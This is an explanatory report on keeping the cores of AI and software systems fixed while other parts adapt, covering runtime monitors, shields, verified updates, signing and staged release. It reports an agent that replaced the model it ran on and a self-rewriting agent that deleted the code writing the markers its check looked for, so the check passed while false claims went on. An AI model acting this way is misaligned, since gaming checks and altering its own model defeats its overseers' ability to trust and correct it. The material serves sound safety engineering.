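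Irregular also demonstrated two side effects of such retraining. The new model could absorb sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the original source. For the insurer, a patient's details could end up in the weights and remain there after the patient's file was deleted. In another demonstration, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Both effects reached every service that used the shared model, including those unrelated to the original complaint.

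Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may change the model at all, and evaluating and approving any new model separately. This recommendation supports better permissions and checking. An agent that could train a copy but not deploy it could still have found the same solution, and a person could then have tested whether the new model had stopped refusing requests that the original refused before anyone used it.

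Freezing, as defined here, would also have prevented the replacement, but only if the freeze was technically enforced. Many companies would call a model frozen because nobody plans to retrain it, but an agent with permission to overwrite the file could still change it.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The agent in Irregular's experiment changed itself as a side effect of another job. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system specifically to do this. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2007 for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody can prove this for an agent that uses a language model, for example by showing that a new search tool will help the model more than confuse it, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test.

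The process begins with one simple coding agent and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive. High scorers have a better chance, as do agents with few descendants, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The chosen agent reads the records of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature for itself, and edits its own code to add it.
3. The edited agent takes the benchmark. It joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

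The system deliberately keeps some weaker versions, since a change that doesn't help at first may make a later one possible. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two simpler designs did worse, one in which the original agent made all the changes and one that always built on the latest version. Picking the best of many versions by its benchmark score slightly inflates the result, but the improvements also helped with other models and tasks, so most of the gain is probably real.

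These scores are no longer impressive. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system of this kind that reached 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, though its newer language model probably explains part of the rise.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded a version that cheated. Coding agents sometimes claim to have used a tool, such as one that runs tests, when they haven't. The researchers set the system to reduce these false claims and wrote a check that looked for certain markers in the agent's records. One version removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. It got a perfect score because the check had nothing to find, but the false claims continued.

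In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language model's weights and the procedure that chose which agents to build on were already frozen. An agent was still able to cheat because the check relied on records produced by code that the agent could edit. The check and everything it depends on should therefore also be frozen and kept out of the agent's reach. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes a later system, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, which makes cheating harder because the agent can't study the test.

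The case gives little reason to avoid self-rewriting before release. A company could run the whole process during development, choose one agent from the archive, check it with tests that the process never used, and freeze it. If the agent kept rewriting itself in production, the only evidence for each new version would be its own benchmark score.

Repeated changes also leave ordinary faults behind. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) gave agents sequences of three maintenance jobs on real software. Each agent did the later jobs twice, once starting from code left by human developers and once from code it had changed itself. The success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents built on their own work, and it fell in all ten combinations of coding system and model. The main cause was that agents had left earlier tests failing,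 not that their code was harder to maintain. Requiring all the old tests to pass before a change goes in would therefore deal with much of the problem without stopping the changes.

### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can also change a model that its customers rent. Simpson and colleagues found signs of this when they repeated their tests of legal reasoning. GPT-5.4 got 96.6% of the construction insurance cases right in March 2026 and 100% in April, although the prompt, testing software and model name were the same and there was no new version number.

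This was a small improvement. The model went from 56 to 58 correct answers on the set's 58 cases, a difference that could be ordinary variation between runs.

The evidence is much stronger for Claude Opus 4.6, whose score on the 68 spacecraft cases rose from 61 to 67 over the same month. In March the researchers had retested the model ten times on each of the seven cases it failed, and it failed all 70 attempts. By the 3/n rule, its chance of success on these cases was probably no more than about 4% per attempt. In April it must have solved at least six of the seven. If its chance on each were still 4%, the odds of that would be less than one in ten million. Something had changed, but an outsider can't tell whether it was the weights, a hidden instruction or a default setting such as how long the model reasons.

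Simpson and colleagues work for the company that develops the competing rule engine, so they have a reason to stress how unstable hosted models are. But their complaint holds even if the change improved the model. Two applicants with identical facts could have received different decisions a month apart, and the company responsible would have had no record of why. An accuracy figure it gave a regulator in March would have described a model no longer running in April.

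Suppliers sometimes announce that they will change answers without saying which ones. Willison quotes Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude Fable 5 would have safeguards limiting its effectiveness on certain requests without the user seeing it, for example by modifying the prompt. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison understood the target to be work that could speed up AI research, and objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". An insurer using the model to read medical charts would almost certainly never be affected, but if it were, it would have little chance of finding out, since 3,000 test requests at that rate would contain about one altered answer.

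A change by the supplier gives the insurer its strongest reason of all these cases to want a frozen part, but the insurer also has the least power to get one here because it doesn't hold the weights. It can ask the supplier for a fixed version and advance notice, and it can rerun its saved claims every week. It should compare the answers claim by claim, because an update that corrects ten claims and spoils ten others leaves the total score unchanged. If that isn't enough, it can run an open-weights model on its own computers. The supplier then can't change the model, but the insurer must also prevent its own maintenance agents from changing it.

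## Can a fixed core safely contain parts that adapt?

The insurer may want its coverage decisions frozen but its list of fraud signals updated every night. It can put a fixed monitor between the adaptive component and the outside world, check every adaptation before it takes effect, or have the system write what it learns into files that people read and approve. Each design needs a clear boundary between the fixed and adaptive parts, and that boundary can fail even if the core never changes.

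### A fixed monitor over an adaptive part

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before its ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce *runtime assurance*, in which a simple, thoroughly checked mechanism monitors a controller that nobody can fully verify and overrides it when necessary. The controller in this case was the pilot, but it could also be a neural network that is still learning.

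A common form is the *Simplex architecture*. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides between them:

1. The high-performance controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor looks at the state of the system and works out whether the safe controller could still prevent an accident if it took over a moment later.
3. If it could, the action goes through. If not, the safe controller takes over now.
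4. The safe controller keeps control until some condition for handing it back is met.

Engineers certify the monitor and the safe controller in advance, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains. The safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the controller it backs up, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to the design. A car's safe controller may only be able to stop the car, and an aircraft's may only be able to fly it in circles.

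Simplex suits a frozen core because the safety proof doesn't depend on how the high-performance controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that nobody has to repeat the verification when that controller changes. A company could retrain it every night, for example, and still rely on the same proof.

#### A speed limit that rain makes unsafe

Suppose an adaptive program drives a car towards an obstacle at distance d, and the brakes slow the car by a metres per second every second. From speed v, the car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. It can stop in time only if that is no more than d, so the monitor enforces

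v ≤ √(2ad)

Hobbs and colleagues derive the same limit for a = 1. With a = 4 m/s² and d = 50 m, the cap is √400 = 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The monitor does not restrict the program below the cap, and brakes when the car reaches it. The formula ignores reaction time, and a delay of a tenth of a second would add 2 metres to the stopping distance at this speed.

The monitor has to act well before anything goes wrong. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that obey the safety rule now from the smaller set in which the system can keep obeying it. The monitor has to keep the car inside the smaller set.

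Now it rains, and the brakes manage only 2 m/s². The true limit is √200, or about 14 m/s, but the monitor still allows 20. At that speed the car needs 100 metres to stop, so it reaches the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 · 2 · 50) = √200 ≈ 14 m/s

The monitor's code is unchanged, and its proof is still valid for a dry road. But the number 4, which somebody froze into the core as a fact about the world, is no longer correct.

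The engineer could set a to 2 permanently, but the car would then drive 30% slower than necessary in dry weather and still be unsafe on ice. The car could instead measure its grip on the road, which would make safety depend on the measurement too. Hobbs and colleagues describe proofs that cover a whole range of conditions. Here, such a proof would use the lowest value of a in the range, and someone would still have to decide how slippery the road can get.

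*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a small rover that a neural network steers down a corridor. A monitor caps the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and 1 m/s when it is closer, and stops the rover when it gets too close. The researchers had to find these limits by experiment because the wheels slid on the corridor floor, so a different floor would presumably require new experiments.

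The monitor runs in its own virtual machine without Internet access, where an attacker who takes over the neural network can't reach it. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test, the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the network's top speed, and the monitor slowed the rover whenever it came too near a wall.

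The side zones are less convincing. The researchers tested the zone in front of the rover at its full speed of about 3 m/s, but they deliberately made the side zones smaller because the corridor is only two metres wide and larger zones would have caused constant false stops. They justify the smaller size partly by the network's normal limit of 1 m/s, but the monitor is not supposed to rely on the network, and the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover didn't crash, but a single run is weak evidence.

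#### When the monitor intervenes too often

A monitor can also fail by being too careful. The requirements for Auto GCAS were, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last, but the system can't prevent any if pilots switch it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead them to do that. The designers had test pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from these tests that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to recover.

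Simplex designs differ in whether the safe controller can hand control back. In the traditional version, it keeps control forever once it has taken over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The version proposed in that paper retrains the neural controller after it proposes something unsafe and can then return control to it, so the adaptive part learns from the monitor's interventions. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof of the safe controller, so even the backup can be a neural network that sometimes gives unsafe commands. Safety then depends entirely on the checking code and its model of the aircraft or robot.

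#### Shields for agents that are still learning

An agent that learns by reinforcement will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) add a *shield* to enforce safety rules. The shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions, or sit after it and replace only unsafe actions. Either way, it enforces the rules from the start of training, however badly the agent performs.

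Software computes the shield in advance by treating the task as a game against the environment. It first marks every forbidden state. It then marks every state from which the environment could force the system into a marked one, and repeats this second step until there are no more to mark. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

Suppose a tank must always hold at least 1 litre. People draw up to 2 litres a second, and the refill valve can match that rate, but water starts flowing only a second after the valve opens. With the valve closed and 5 litres in the tank, the agent can safely wait another second, because at least 3 litres will be left then and at least 1 when the refill begins. With 4 litres, waiting could leave 2, and the tank could be empty before any water arrives. The shield therefore opens the valve whenever the level is below 5 litres, even if the agent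 has learned that waiting saves money.

If people start to draw 3 litres a second, the shield fails because its model doesn't allow for that much. The speed limit fails in the rain for the same reason. Alshiekh and colleagues don't require an exact model of the environment, but the model has to allow for everything the real environment might do.

A shield, like a Simplex monitor, treats the learned controller as a black box. *Follow the STARs* (2025) contrasts this with methods that build the rules into the controller itself, so engineers have to construct a new one whenever the goals or conditions change.

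The insurer could put a monitor over its fraud list. The core would let the list do only one thing, which is send a claim to a person. This guarantees that the list can never refuse a patient, however it changes. It doesn't prevent delay, because the list could still send every claim to a person and make patients wait for weeks.

A monitor is much less useful for checking how the language model reads charts than for detecting danger on the road, where the car can measure distance and speed. When the model attributes a mother's diabetes to the patient, all four values look normal. To spot the error, a monitor would have to read the chart better than the model does.

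### Checking each adaptation before it takes effect

A fixed checker can limit how an adaptive part changes, rather than what it does. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) proposes that an agent change its plan in small steps and verify the plan again after each one. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human. Gordon replaces that law with narrower properties that a program can check, such as "never delete a user's file".

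In Gordon's running example, a rover on another planet collects samples and gives them to a second rover, which takes them to a lander. Each machine's plan charts its states, the actions it may take in each state, and the state that follows. One property is that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth. Another is that whenever the first rover hands over samples, the lander eventually receives something.

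Engineers verify the plans before the mission. During the mission, a machine may change one detail of its plan, and a checker tests whether the verified properties still hold. If they don't, the machine drops the change and tries another without having to wait for people on Earth.

#### Changes that need no check

Some changes can't break anything. Let S be the set of all action sequences that the old plan allows, and S′ the set that the new plan allows. If the machine only removes an option, then

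S′ ⊆ S

and anything true of every sequence in S is also true of every sequence in S′. Removing options is therefore always safe in this sense, and the machine can skip the check. (It could remove so many that it does nothing at all, which Gordon says needs a separate test.)

Adding an option has no such guarantee. Some changes that redirect an option are guaranteed to preserve some properties but not others. If a rover stays where it is in a situation where it used to move on, it does nothing forbidden that it didn't do before, so the "never" properties of a single plan still hold. But it might now wait forever, so the "eventually" properties need to be checked again.

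The insurer could use this result by letting an adaptive component do only one thing: take claims out of automatic approval and pass them to a person. The program would still never automatically approve an ineligible patient, and nobody would have to prove that again. If the component could add new routes to approval, each addition would need a check.

#### How much time a partial check saves

For other changes, Gordon wrote algorithms that re-examine only the part of the plan that a change can affect. The tests used three agents with up to 45 states each, for a joint plan of about 91,000 states. After a general kind of change, a full check of a "never" property took 0.40 seconds, while the partial check took less than 0.002 seconds.

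In Gordon's most striking result, the fastest partial check was half a billion times faster than the full check. Both checked "eventually" properties after a change that allows an extra action in some state. The full check took an average of 2,871 seconds, or 48 minutes, and the fastest partial check took six millionths of a second.

Much of this difference arose because the full check found 12,553 violations on average and started a further search for each, while the partial check gave a yes or no about one step in the plan. After a different kind of change that happened to cause no violations, the full check took only 0.77 seconds on plans of the same size. If the full check had stopped at the first violation, the speedup would probably have been much smaller, though still large.

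The fast check never accepts a change that breaks the property, but it also rejects many good changes. A third of its answers were false alarms on the smaller plans, and half were on the larger ones. Gordon argues that the check is so fast that the agent can try other changes until one passes, which works if the agent has many acceptable ways to adapt. A more basic limit is that the method can't handle chance or deadlines, so it can show that the lander eventually receives samples but not that it does so within an hour.

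#### Programs that people load into a running kernel

Linux uses this approach in a feature called eBPF, which lets an administrator load a small program into a running kernel, for example to filter network traffic, without installing a new kernel. Before the program runs, a part of the kernel called the verifier follows the paths the program could take and tracks the range of values each variable could have. It rejects any program that might read memory it isn't allowed to access or might never finish. If a table has 20 entries, for instance, the verifier rejects a program that might read a 21st.

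The verifier protects the kernel but doesn't check whether a program does its job, so a filter that blocks every legitimate visitor can pass. The kernel's safety also depends on the verifier being correct. In 2020, a mistake in how the verifier tracked the results of 32-bit arithmetic allowed a program it had approved to read and write the kernel's memory.

#### Reusing a proof about a neural network

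A neural network that somebody retrains needs a new proof, but parts of the old one may carry over. The small network in the earlier example had an output y = h₁ − h₂, with h₁ at least 0.3 and h₂ at most 0.1, so y was at least 0.2. Suppose retraining changes only the last step, to y = h₁ − 2h₂. The ranges for h₁ and h₂ still hold, and one line of arithmetic completes the new proof:

0.3 − 2 · 0.1 = 0.1

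This lower bound is still positive. If the last step becomes h₁ − 4h₂, the same arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.1, which doesn't prove that the output stays positive, even though an exact calculation shows that it never falls below 0.1. The engineer then has to do the harder calculation or reject a good update.

Tools for *incremental verification* apply this idea to larger networks. They can also record how the old proof divided the problem into cases and try the same division first on the new network. This helps most when the change is small, such as rounding the weights to save memory. If retraining has changed the weights in every layer, less of the old proof is likely to be useful. These tools also need an old proof to start from, which large language models don't yet have.

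### An email program that rewrites itself on request

The changes in Gordon's tests were tiny edits to a chart. In *User-Guided Evolution*, Dong, Tinnes and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent edit the source code of a real email client, Mailspring, whenever a user asks for a feature. A fixed *adaptation kernel* controls the process, and an *adaptation envelope* states what may change. In Mailspring, agents may edit the interface code and its tests, but not the mail-synchronising engine, the list of outside libraries, or the adaptation kernel.

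A request goes through these steps:

1. An agent that can read the code but not change it decides whether the request fits the envelope, and asks the user about anything unclear.
2. A second agent writes the change on a separate copy of the code. The kernel checks each edit as the agent makes it, and rejects any that touches a protected file or imports a forbidden module.
3. The kernel runs Mailspring's full set of tests on the result. If something fails, the agent gets the error messages and up to ten attempts at a repair.
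4. The kernel packages the new version, tests that it starts, and switches the user over to it. The user can undo the change.

Dong and colleagues tested the system with 28 requests. Fifteen were popular suggestions from Mailspring's forum, eight were suggestions the maintainers had turned down, and five were bad ideas the researchers wrote themselves, such as a tool for sending fake Microsoft login pages. The system rejected all five bad ideas within 24 seconds. It accepted 13 of the other 23 requests and put 12 changes into use, typically seven minutes after the request. Ten of the 12 worked as the user had asked.

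The system rejected all five requests, but by the formula used earlier for error-free trials, it could still accept up to 45% of such requests. The five requests also stated their purpose openly, whereas a real attacker would disguise it, for example by asking for a "newsletter template". The researchers acknowledge that code inside the envelope can still reach the network and account data through the program's own functions, so the checks reduce the risk of misuse but don't eliminate it.

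#### What the checks missed

Two changes passed every test but didn't work properly. One let users choose their own notification sound. The agent's tests passed because they simulated the playback, but in the real program a security rule blocked the sound file and the notification was silent. The other added support for Markdown, a simple way to format text, but handled tables and task lists incorrectly. Dong and colleagues explain that an agent's tests share the assumptions of its code. This is also how Philipp's agents could get a protocol wrong and still pass their own tests.

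The system also built a "check mail" button that the maintainers had rejected as redundant because new mail already arrives instantly. The button worked but had no visible effect, and nothing in the envelope required features to be useful.

#### What the boundary put out of reach

The system rejected the three most popular suggestions because they all needed changes to the protected synchronisation engine. Together with two others, they had 268 of the 413 votes (65%) for the forum suggestions in the study. The most popular was an option to turn off the grouping of messages into conversations, which depends on how the engine stores mail, although it sounds like a small change to the display.

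A company can learn from these refusals. If many users ask for something the boundary forbids, that is a reason for people to change the core in its next release or redraw the boundary. Letting the adaptive part redraw the boundary itself would be a mistake, and Dong and colleagues leave that decision to the company.

Undoing a change restores the earlier version of the program, but it doesn't unsend an email that the faulty version sent, and it may not recover deleted data. The study also started each request from a fresh copy of Mailspring, so it didn't test how changes work together. Seven of the 12 changes edited the same settings file and could conflict if a user kept several of them. The researchers don't propose this design for aircraft or medical devices, where they expect limits on what users may change.

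### Learning stored in files that people can read

A system can also learn while its weights stay fixed by writing lessons to ordinary files, which zby calls deploy-time learning. In zby's comparison, these lessons remain after a conversation ends, as lessons in the weights do, but people can read them, which they can't do with lessons in the weights. A programmer can also compare a file with its previous version or restore that version.

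When people or agents notice that the system keeps making the same mistake, one of them, often an agent, writes the lesson in a file. A reviewer checks the exact changes to the file, tests run, and the new version goes into use under its own number. This amounts to a series of small, checked releases if the reviewer approves each change before it takes effect. But if the agent can save the file and use it immediately, the file is an adaptive component, however readable it is.

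How much the insurer can verify depends on the form of the lesson. zby arranges the forms in order, from prompts to code. Take the clinic that writes patients' weights in pounds without saying so:

| Where the lesson goes | What the insurer writes | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "This clinic records weights in pounds" | A person can read it, but has to try it to see whether the model obeys |
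| Output format | The model must return a unit with every weight | Code can reject a missing unit but not a wrong one |
| Test of the model's output | A note saying "220" must produce 99.8 kg | How often the model gets it right |
| Code | Multiply this clinic's weights by 0.4536 | Right or wrong, in milliseconds |

zby's own example is a program that reads a table of data and writes a report. At first, a language model did everything, including the arithmetic. In the improved version, code computes the averages and trends, and the model only explains what they mean for the business.

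Once a lesson is moved into code, the program applies it every time, even when it is wrong. zby warns against doing this before enough cases have shown which rule is right. If the clinic switches to kilograms in June, the code will still convert from pounds and record a 100 kg patient as weighing 45 kg. If the patient is 1.75 metres tall, the body mass index falls from 33 to 15, and the program may refuse the claim. The specification's range check of 10 to 100 wouldn't catch the error. A model with the instruction in its prompt might have flagged a weight of 45 kg for a patient whose doctor describes them as obese, but nobody could rely on it to do so.

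Tests can also preserve mistakes. If an agent writes a test with a wrong expected answer, every later version has to reproduce the error to pass. zby therefore wants a person to review what the agent writes. But storing what an agent learns in a file is safer than storing it in model weights only if someone reads the file. The agents in Mao and colleagues' experiments also saved their harmful procedures as skills and reused them in later sessions without anyone reviewing them.

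### How a data file crashed a tested driver

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows what can happen when a company treats such files as outside the core. CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, includes a driver that runs in the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole computer. The driver's code changes only through tested releases. To keep up with new attacks, the company also sends out content files containing patterns of suspicious behaviour, which the software's content interpreter reads.

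CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a months-old mismatch. In February 2024 the company released version 7.11 with a new type of pattern. The type's definition had 21 fields, but the code gave the interpreter only 20 values to compare with them.

Nobody noticed, because every test, including the 12 fixed cases in the automated tests, used a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never needed the missing value. The first content files that the company sent to customers also used the wildcard and worked without trouble.

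On July 19 a new file contained a real condition for the 21st field. A separate program, the content validator, had approved the file because it too expected 21 values. On customers' computers, where the code had not changed since the day before, the interpreter looked for the 21st value in a list of 20, read past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's report insists that such content "is configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". In the usual language of programmers this is correct. But if the interpreter's result is

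result = core(file, input)

then a new file can change the result as surely as new code can. A test with January's file is evidence about the core with January's file. Microsoft's certification tests for the driver used the latest content files at the time, and so couldn't cover a file that didn't exist yet. Data that a core interprets is part of its behaviour, and the insurer has to verify it as such.

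CrowdStrike changed both the fixed core and the process for updating its content. It quickly changed the validator to allow only wildcards in the 21st field, which kept dangerous files away from the existing driver. It also added a check to stop the interpreter from reading past the end of the list, and made the code supply all 21 values. These core changes needed a new release, which the company planned for August 9. CrowdStrike also began testing every new content file in its update process and using a staged rollout for these files.

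The check in the interpreter is the stronger protection against crashes because it works for every file, including ones that the validator wrongly approves. The Linux verifier would have applied the same kind of rule to a program before loading it. But neither check would help the insurer if its coverage table gave the body mass index threshold as 3.0 instead of 30. The program would run without crashing and approve everybody for whom cheaper treatments had failed. To catch that error, the insurer has to run its saved claims through the exact core that will read the new table and check how the decisions change.

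### What each design can guarantee

| Design | What it can guarantee | What has to be true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed monitor | The system stays out of a defined danger, whatever the adaptive part does | The measurements and the model of the world are right, and the fallback works | Whether the adaptive part does its job well |
| Check before each change | Every accepted version has the properties that the checker proves | The checker is correct and examines exactly what will run | Properties that nobody wrote down, and all changes that the boundary forbids |
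| Readable files | People can see, compare and undo each lesson | Somebody reads the files, and the core interprets them as that person expects | Whether the system follows the lesson, unless code enforces it |

If the only checks before a change are tests, as in Mailspring, the guarantee is weaker than the one in the table, because tests show only how the new version behaved in the cases tested.

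The designs work better together because they fail for different reasons. The insurer could store its fraud signals in a readable file with a version number. Each night, before a new file takes effect, the core could process last month's claims with both the old file and the new one. If the new file would send many more claims to a person, the insurer keeps the old one until somebody has looked at the difference. Because the core can use the file only to pass claims to a person, a bad file that passes this check can delay treatment but can't cause it to be refused.

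## How is a locked core updated and rolled back?

An insurer that freezes version 1.4 of its claims program needs a way to prevent changes to it and a controlled way to install version 1.5. A written rule against changes isn't enough. The agent in Irregular's experiment could replace the model it ran on because it had permission to overwrite the model's file.

### How the lock is enforced

The basic tool is a *cryptographic fingerprint*, or hash. A standard formula turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 64 characters, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. If somebody changes the body mass index threshold from 30 to 3.0, the file no longer matches the fingerprint the insurer recorded at release. The insurer fingerprints every file that affects decisions, including the weights, the prompt and the settings, and keeps the fingerprints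 in one list.

An intruder who can change the program may be able to change the list too, so the person responsible for releases signs the list with a secret key, and every production computer checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved these exact files, but not that the files are correct.

Signing also fails if an intruder controls the computer that compiles the source code, because the insurer would then sign a program that differs from the code people reviewed. A *reproducible build* guards against this by requiring two independent computers to produce identical bytes from the same source. This takes some care because compilers often insert details such as the date. The method rarely works for the weights of a large neural network, since training the model again usually gives slightly different numbers. The insurer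 can only record where the weights came from and fingerprint them.

In production, the program is stored in read-only storage. When a computer starts, it compares each file with the signed list and stops if any file differs. An intruder could tamper with the software that makes this comparison, so many devices keep the first part of that software in a chip that nobody can rewrite. Each part then checks the next before starting it.

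A check at start-up misses anything that changes later. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) report such a change in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*. They are developing Tantular Cyber, which uses ordinary code to find security flaws in source code and a small language model on the user's own computer to explain them in Indonesian. While they were comparing models, Ollama, the software that runs them, switched two of the models to new weight files in an automatic "compatibility migration". The first requests went to the old files and the rest to the new ones. One of the new files was identical to Tantular's own weights, so for the rest of that test the researchers were comparing their model with itself.

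The researchers' testing software recorded the files' fingerprints only at the start, so the original report listed the wrong files. They now plan to take fingerprints before and after every response, and to exclude any result whose fingerprints changed or are missing. Nobody had attacked the system or decided to update it. If the storage had been read-only, the change would probably have caused an error message instead of happening silently.

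Permissions matter as much as fingerprints. Ghifiardi and Rachman divide the work among four roles with separate accounts and storage:

- A proposer, which can be an AI agent, sees only the development cases and has no access to production.
- An operator runs approved jobs and records the versions and costs.
- An independent evaluator keeps the hidden test cases and the grading software.
- A release owner decides whether a new version goes out, and may not be the only reviewer of their own research.

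The insurer's build agent would be a proposer. It could rewrite anything in the development copy, but it couldn't read the hidden charts, sign a release or write to a production computer.

### From a fault report to an approved version

Suppose a doctor complains that the program refused a patient with type 2 diabetes. The chart says "NIDDM", an old abbreviation for the disease. The log shows that version 1.4 made the decision, so the insurer first tries to reproduce the mistake with that version.

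Reproducing an earlier result means restoring the code, data, weights, prompts and computing environment that the program used at the time (Alenezi, 2026, *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*). The insurer has kept all of these, so it reruns the chart and finds that the language model doesn't recognise the abbreviation.

Records are easy to neglect. Ghifiardi and Rachman couldn't reproduce their headline figure, that 57% of their model's explanations referred only to evidence it had been shown. They hadn't kept the individual outputs, and the test had started before the code version they recorded for it existed.

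The build agent now adds a sentence to the prompt explaining that NIDDM means type 2 diabetes. The insurer freezes the result as candidate 1.5 and takes new fingerprints, which also show how much needs to be re-verified. The code that applies the coverage rules has the same fingerprint as before, so the proof that it follows the policy for any set of extracted values still holds. But the new sentence could affect how the model reads any chart, so the insurer has to repeat every test of chart reading.

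Some of those charts must be new to the build agent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) separates the cases an agent may use for development from the audit cases used to decide whether its change is adopted. If the agent revises the change after learning an audit result, those cases no longer count as new, and the revised version must be audited on others.

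#### What a candidate has to show

Lonkar proposes that a candidate must improve on at least one chosen goal by a worthwhile amount δ, and that no protected ability may get worse by more than a small amount ε. The candidate must also pass checks, such as limits on what data it can access, and a high score can't make up for failing one. The insurer has to choose δ and ε before seeing any results.

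The protected abilities need a fixed point of comparison. Suppose the insurer allows each release to read charts one percentage point less accurately than the release before. Ten releases could then lose ten points, although every one of them passed. Lonkar instead compares each candidate with a fixed reference version. If the insurer has to replace the reference K times, and each replacement may lose up to ε, the total loss is at most

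(K + 1) · ε

With three replacements and an ε of one point, the bound is four points, no matter how many releases there have been. This assumes that the insurer keeps using the same measure and the same mix of charts.

The grader may also favour the new version, as a language model might if the candidate's style raises its scores. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten candidates, some of them harmful, with a grader that overrated every candidate by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. An approval rule that used the grader's scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 series. A rule that first measured the grader's bias by comparison with a trusted reference accepted no harmful candidates.

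The corrected rule also rejected between a quarter and a half of the good candidates when each test used 5,000 graded cases and 5,000 calibration cases. With 20,000 of each, it accepted all the good candidates, but that is far more charts than an insurer could ask doctors to grade. A less conservative statistical method would need fewer. When the calibration cases understated the grader's bias, the corrected rule accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 series. These results come from simulations with invented numbers and no real agent, but they are a good reason to have people grade some of the charts, chosen at random.

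Say the insurer's doctors check 500 fresh charts and find no new errors. The release owner, who didn't write the change, signs version 1.5 for a trial.

### Gates and a ladder for a system that improves itself

Ghifiardi and Rachman plan to let Tantular's language model improve from use under this kind of control. Software automatically collects feedback and prepares and tests changes in an isolated environment, but a human must approve each new version before it reaches users. Each cycle starts with the cheapest and most reversible kind of change, and moves to the next kind only if measurements show that the previous one wasn't enough.

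| Step | What changes | When the protocol allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prompt, or settings for how the model generates text | Always |
| 2 | The evidence and context that the model sees | The fault concerns what the model sees |
| 3 | A small trained addition to the weights | Steps 1 and 2 weren't enough, and the training data is licensed |
| 4 | A direct edit to the weights | The researchers have replicated the published method, and the edit beats steps 1 and 3 on the same test items |

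Nobody may edit a model file in use. Steps 3 and 4 produce a new file, which has to go through all the tests. Restoring the previous file is therefore easy at every step. The main advantage of starting with the prompt is that people can read exactly what changed. A readable change can still have wide effects, as Anthropic found when an instruction to keep responses short lowered Claude Code's performance.

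A candidate must pass seven gates before its quality counts. For example, it must not reveal planted secrets, produce more errors, or become easier to manipulate through instructions hidden in code. The strictest gate requires the ordinary code that finds the flaws to produce a byte-for-byte identical report. The insurer could copy this gate by feeding the same extracted values to versions 1.4 and 1.5 and rejecting the candidate if any decision differs.

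An earlier test shows why one score isn't enough. A shorter prompt seemed to raise the share of explanations that cited only real evidence from 56% to 72%. The researchers rejected it because the advice on fixing flaws got worse in 12 of 80 cases and better in none. They later noticed that the score left out eight of the 80 explanations because they cited nothing. Including them lowered the share to 65%.

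A candidate that passes every gate can become the default only if the improvement is statistically clear. If the measured improvement is large enough but uncertain, users may opt in to the new version. Ghifiardi and Rachman published the protocol before running the first cycle, so there is no evidence yet that the ladder produces better models. They committed to reporting a negative result.

### How long each stage of a rollout takes

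The insurer's 500 charts can't rule out a rare fault. If version 1.5 misreads one chart in 1,000, the chance that it reads 500 random charts without a mistake is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. A *staged rollout* can reveal such faults in real use while few people depend on the new version.

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a typical order for releasing a change to a model. After the tests, the new version gets *shadow traffic*, copies of live requests that it answers but whose answers nobody receives. It then serves a small share of real users, a stage called a *canary*, and finally everyone. Meta uses a similar process for ordinary software. According to *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026), software monitors the updated machines for a set "bake time" at each stage before the rollout continues, although simple services may skip stages to save time.

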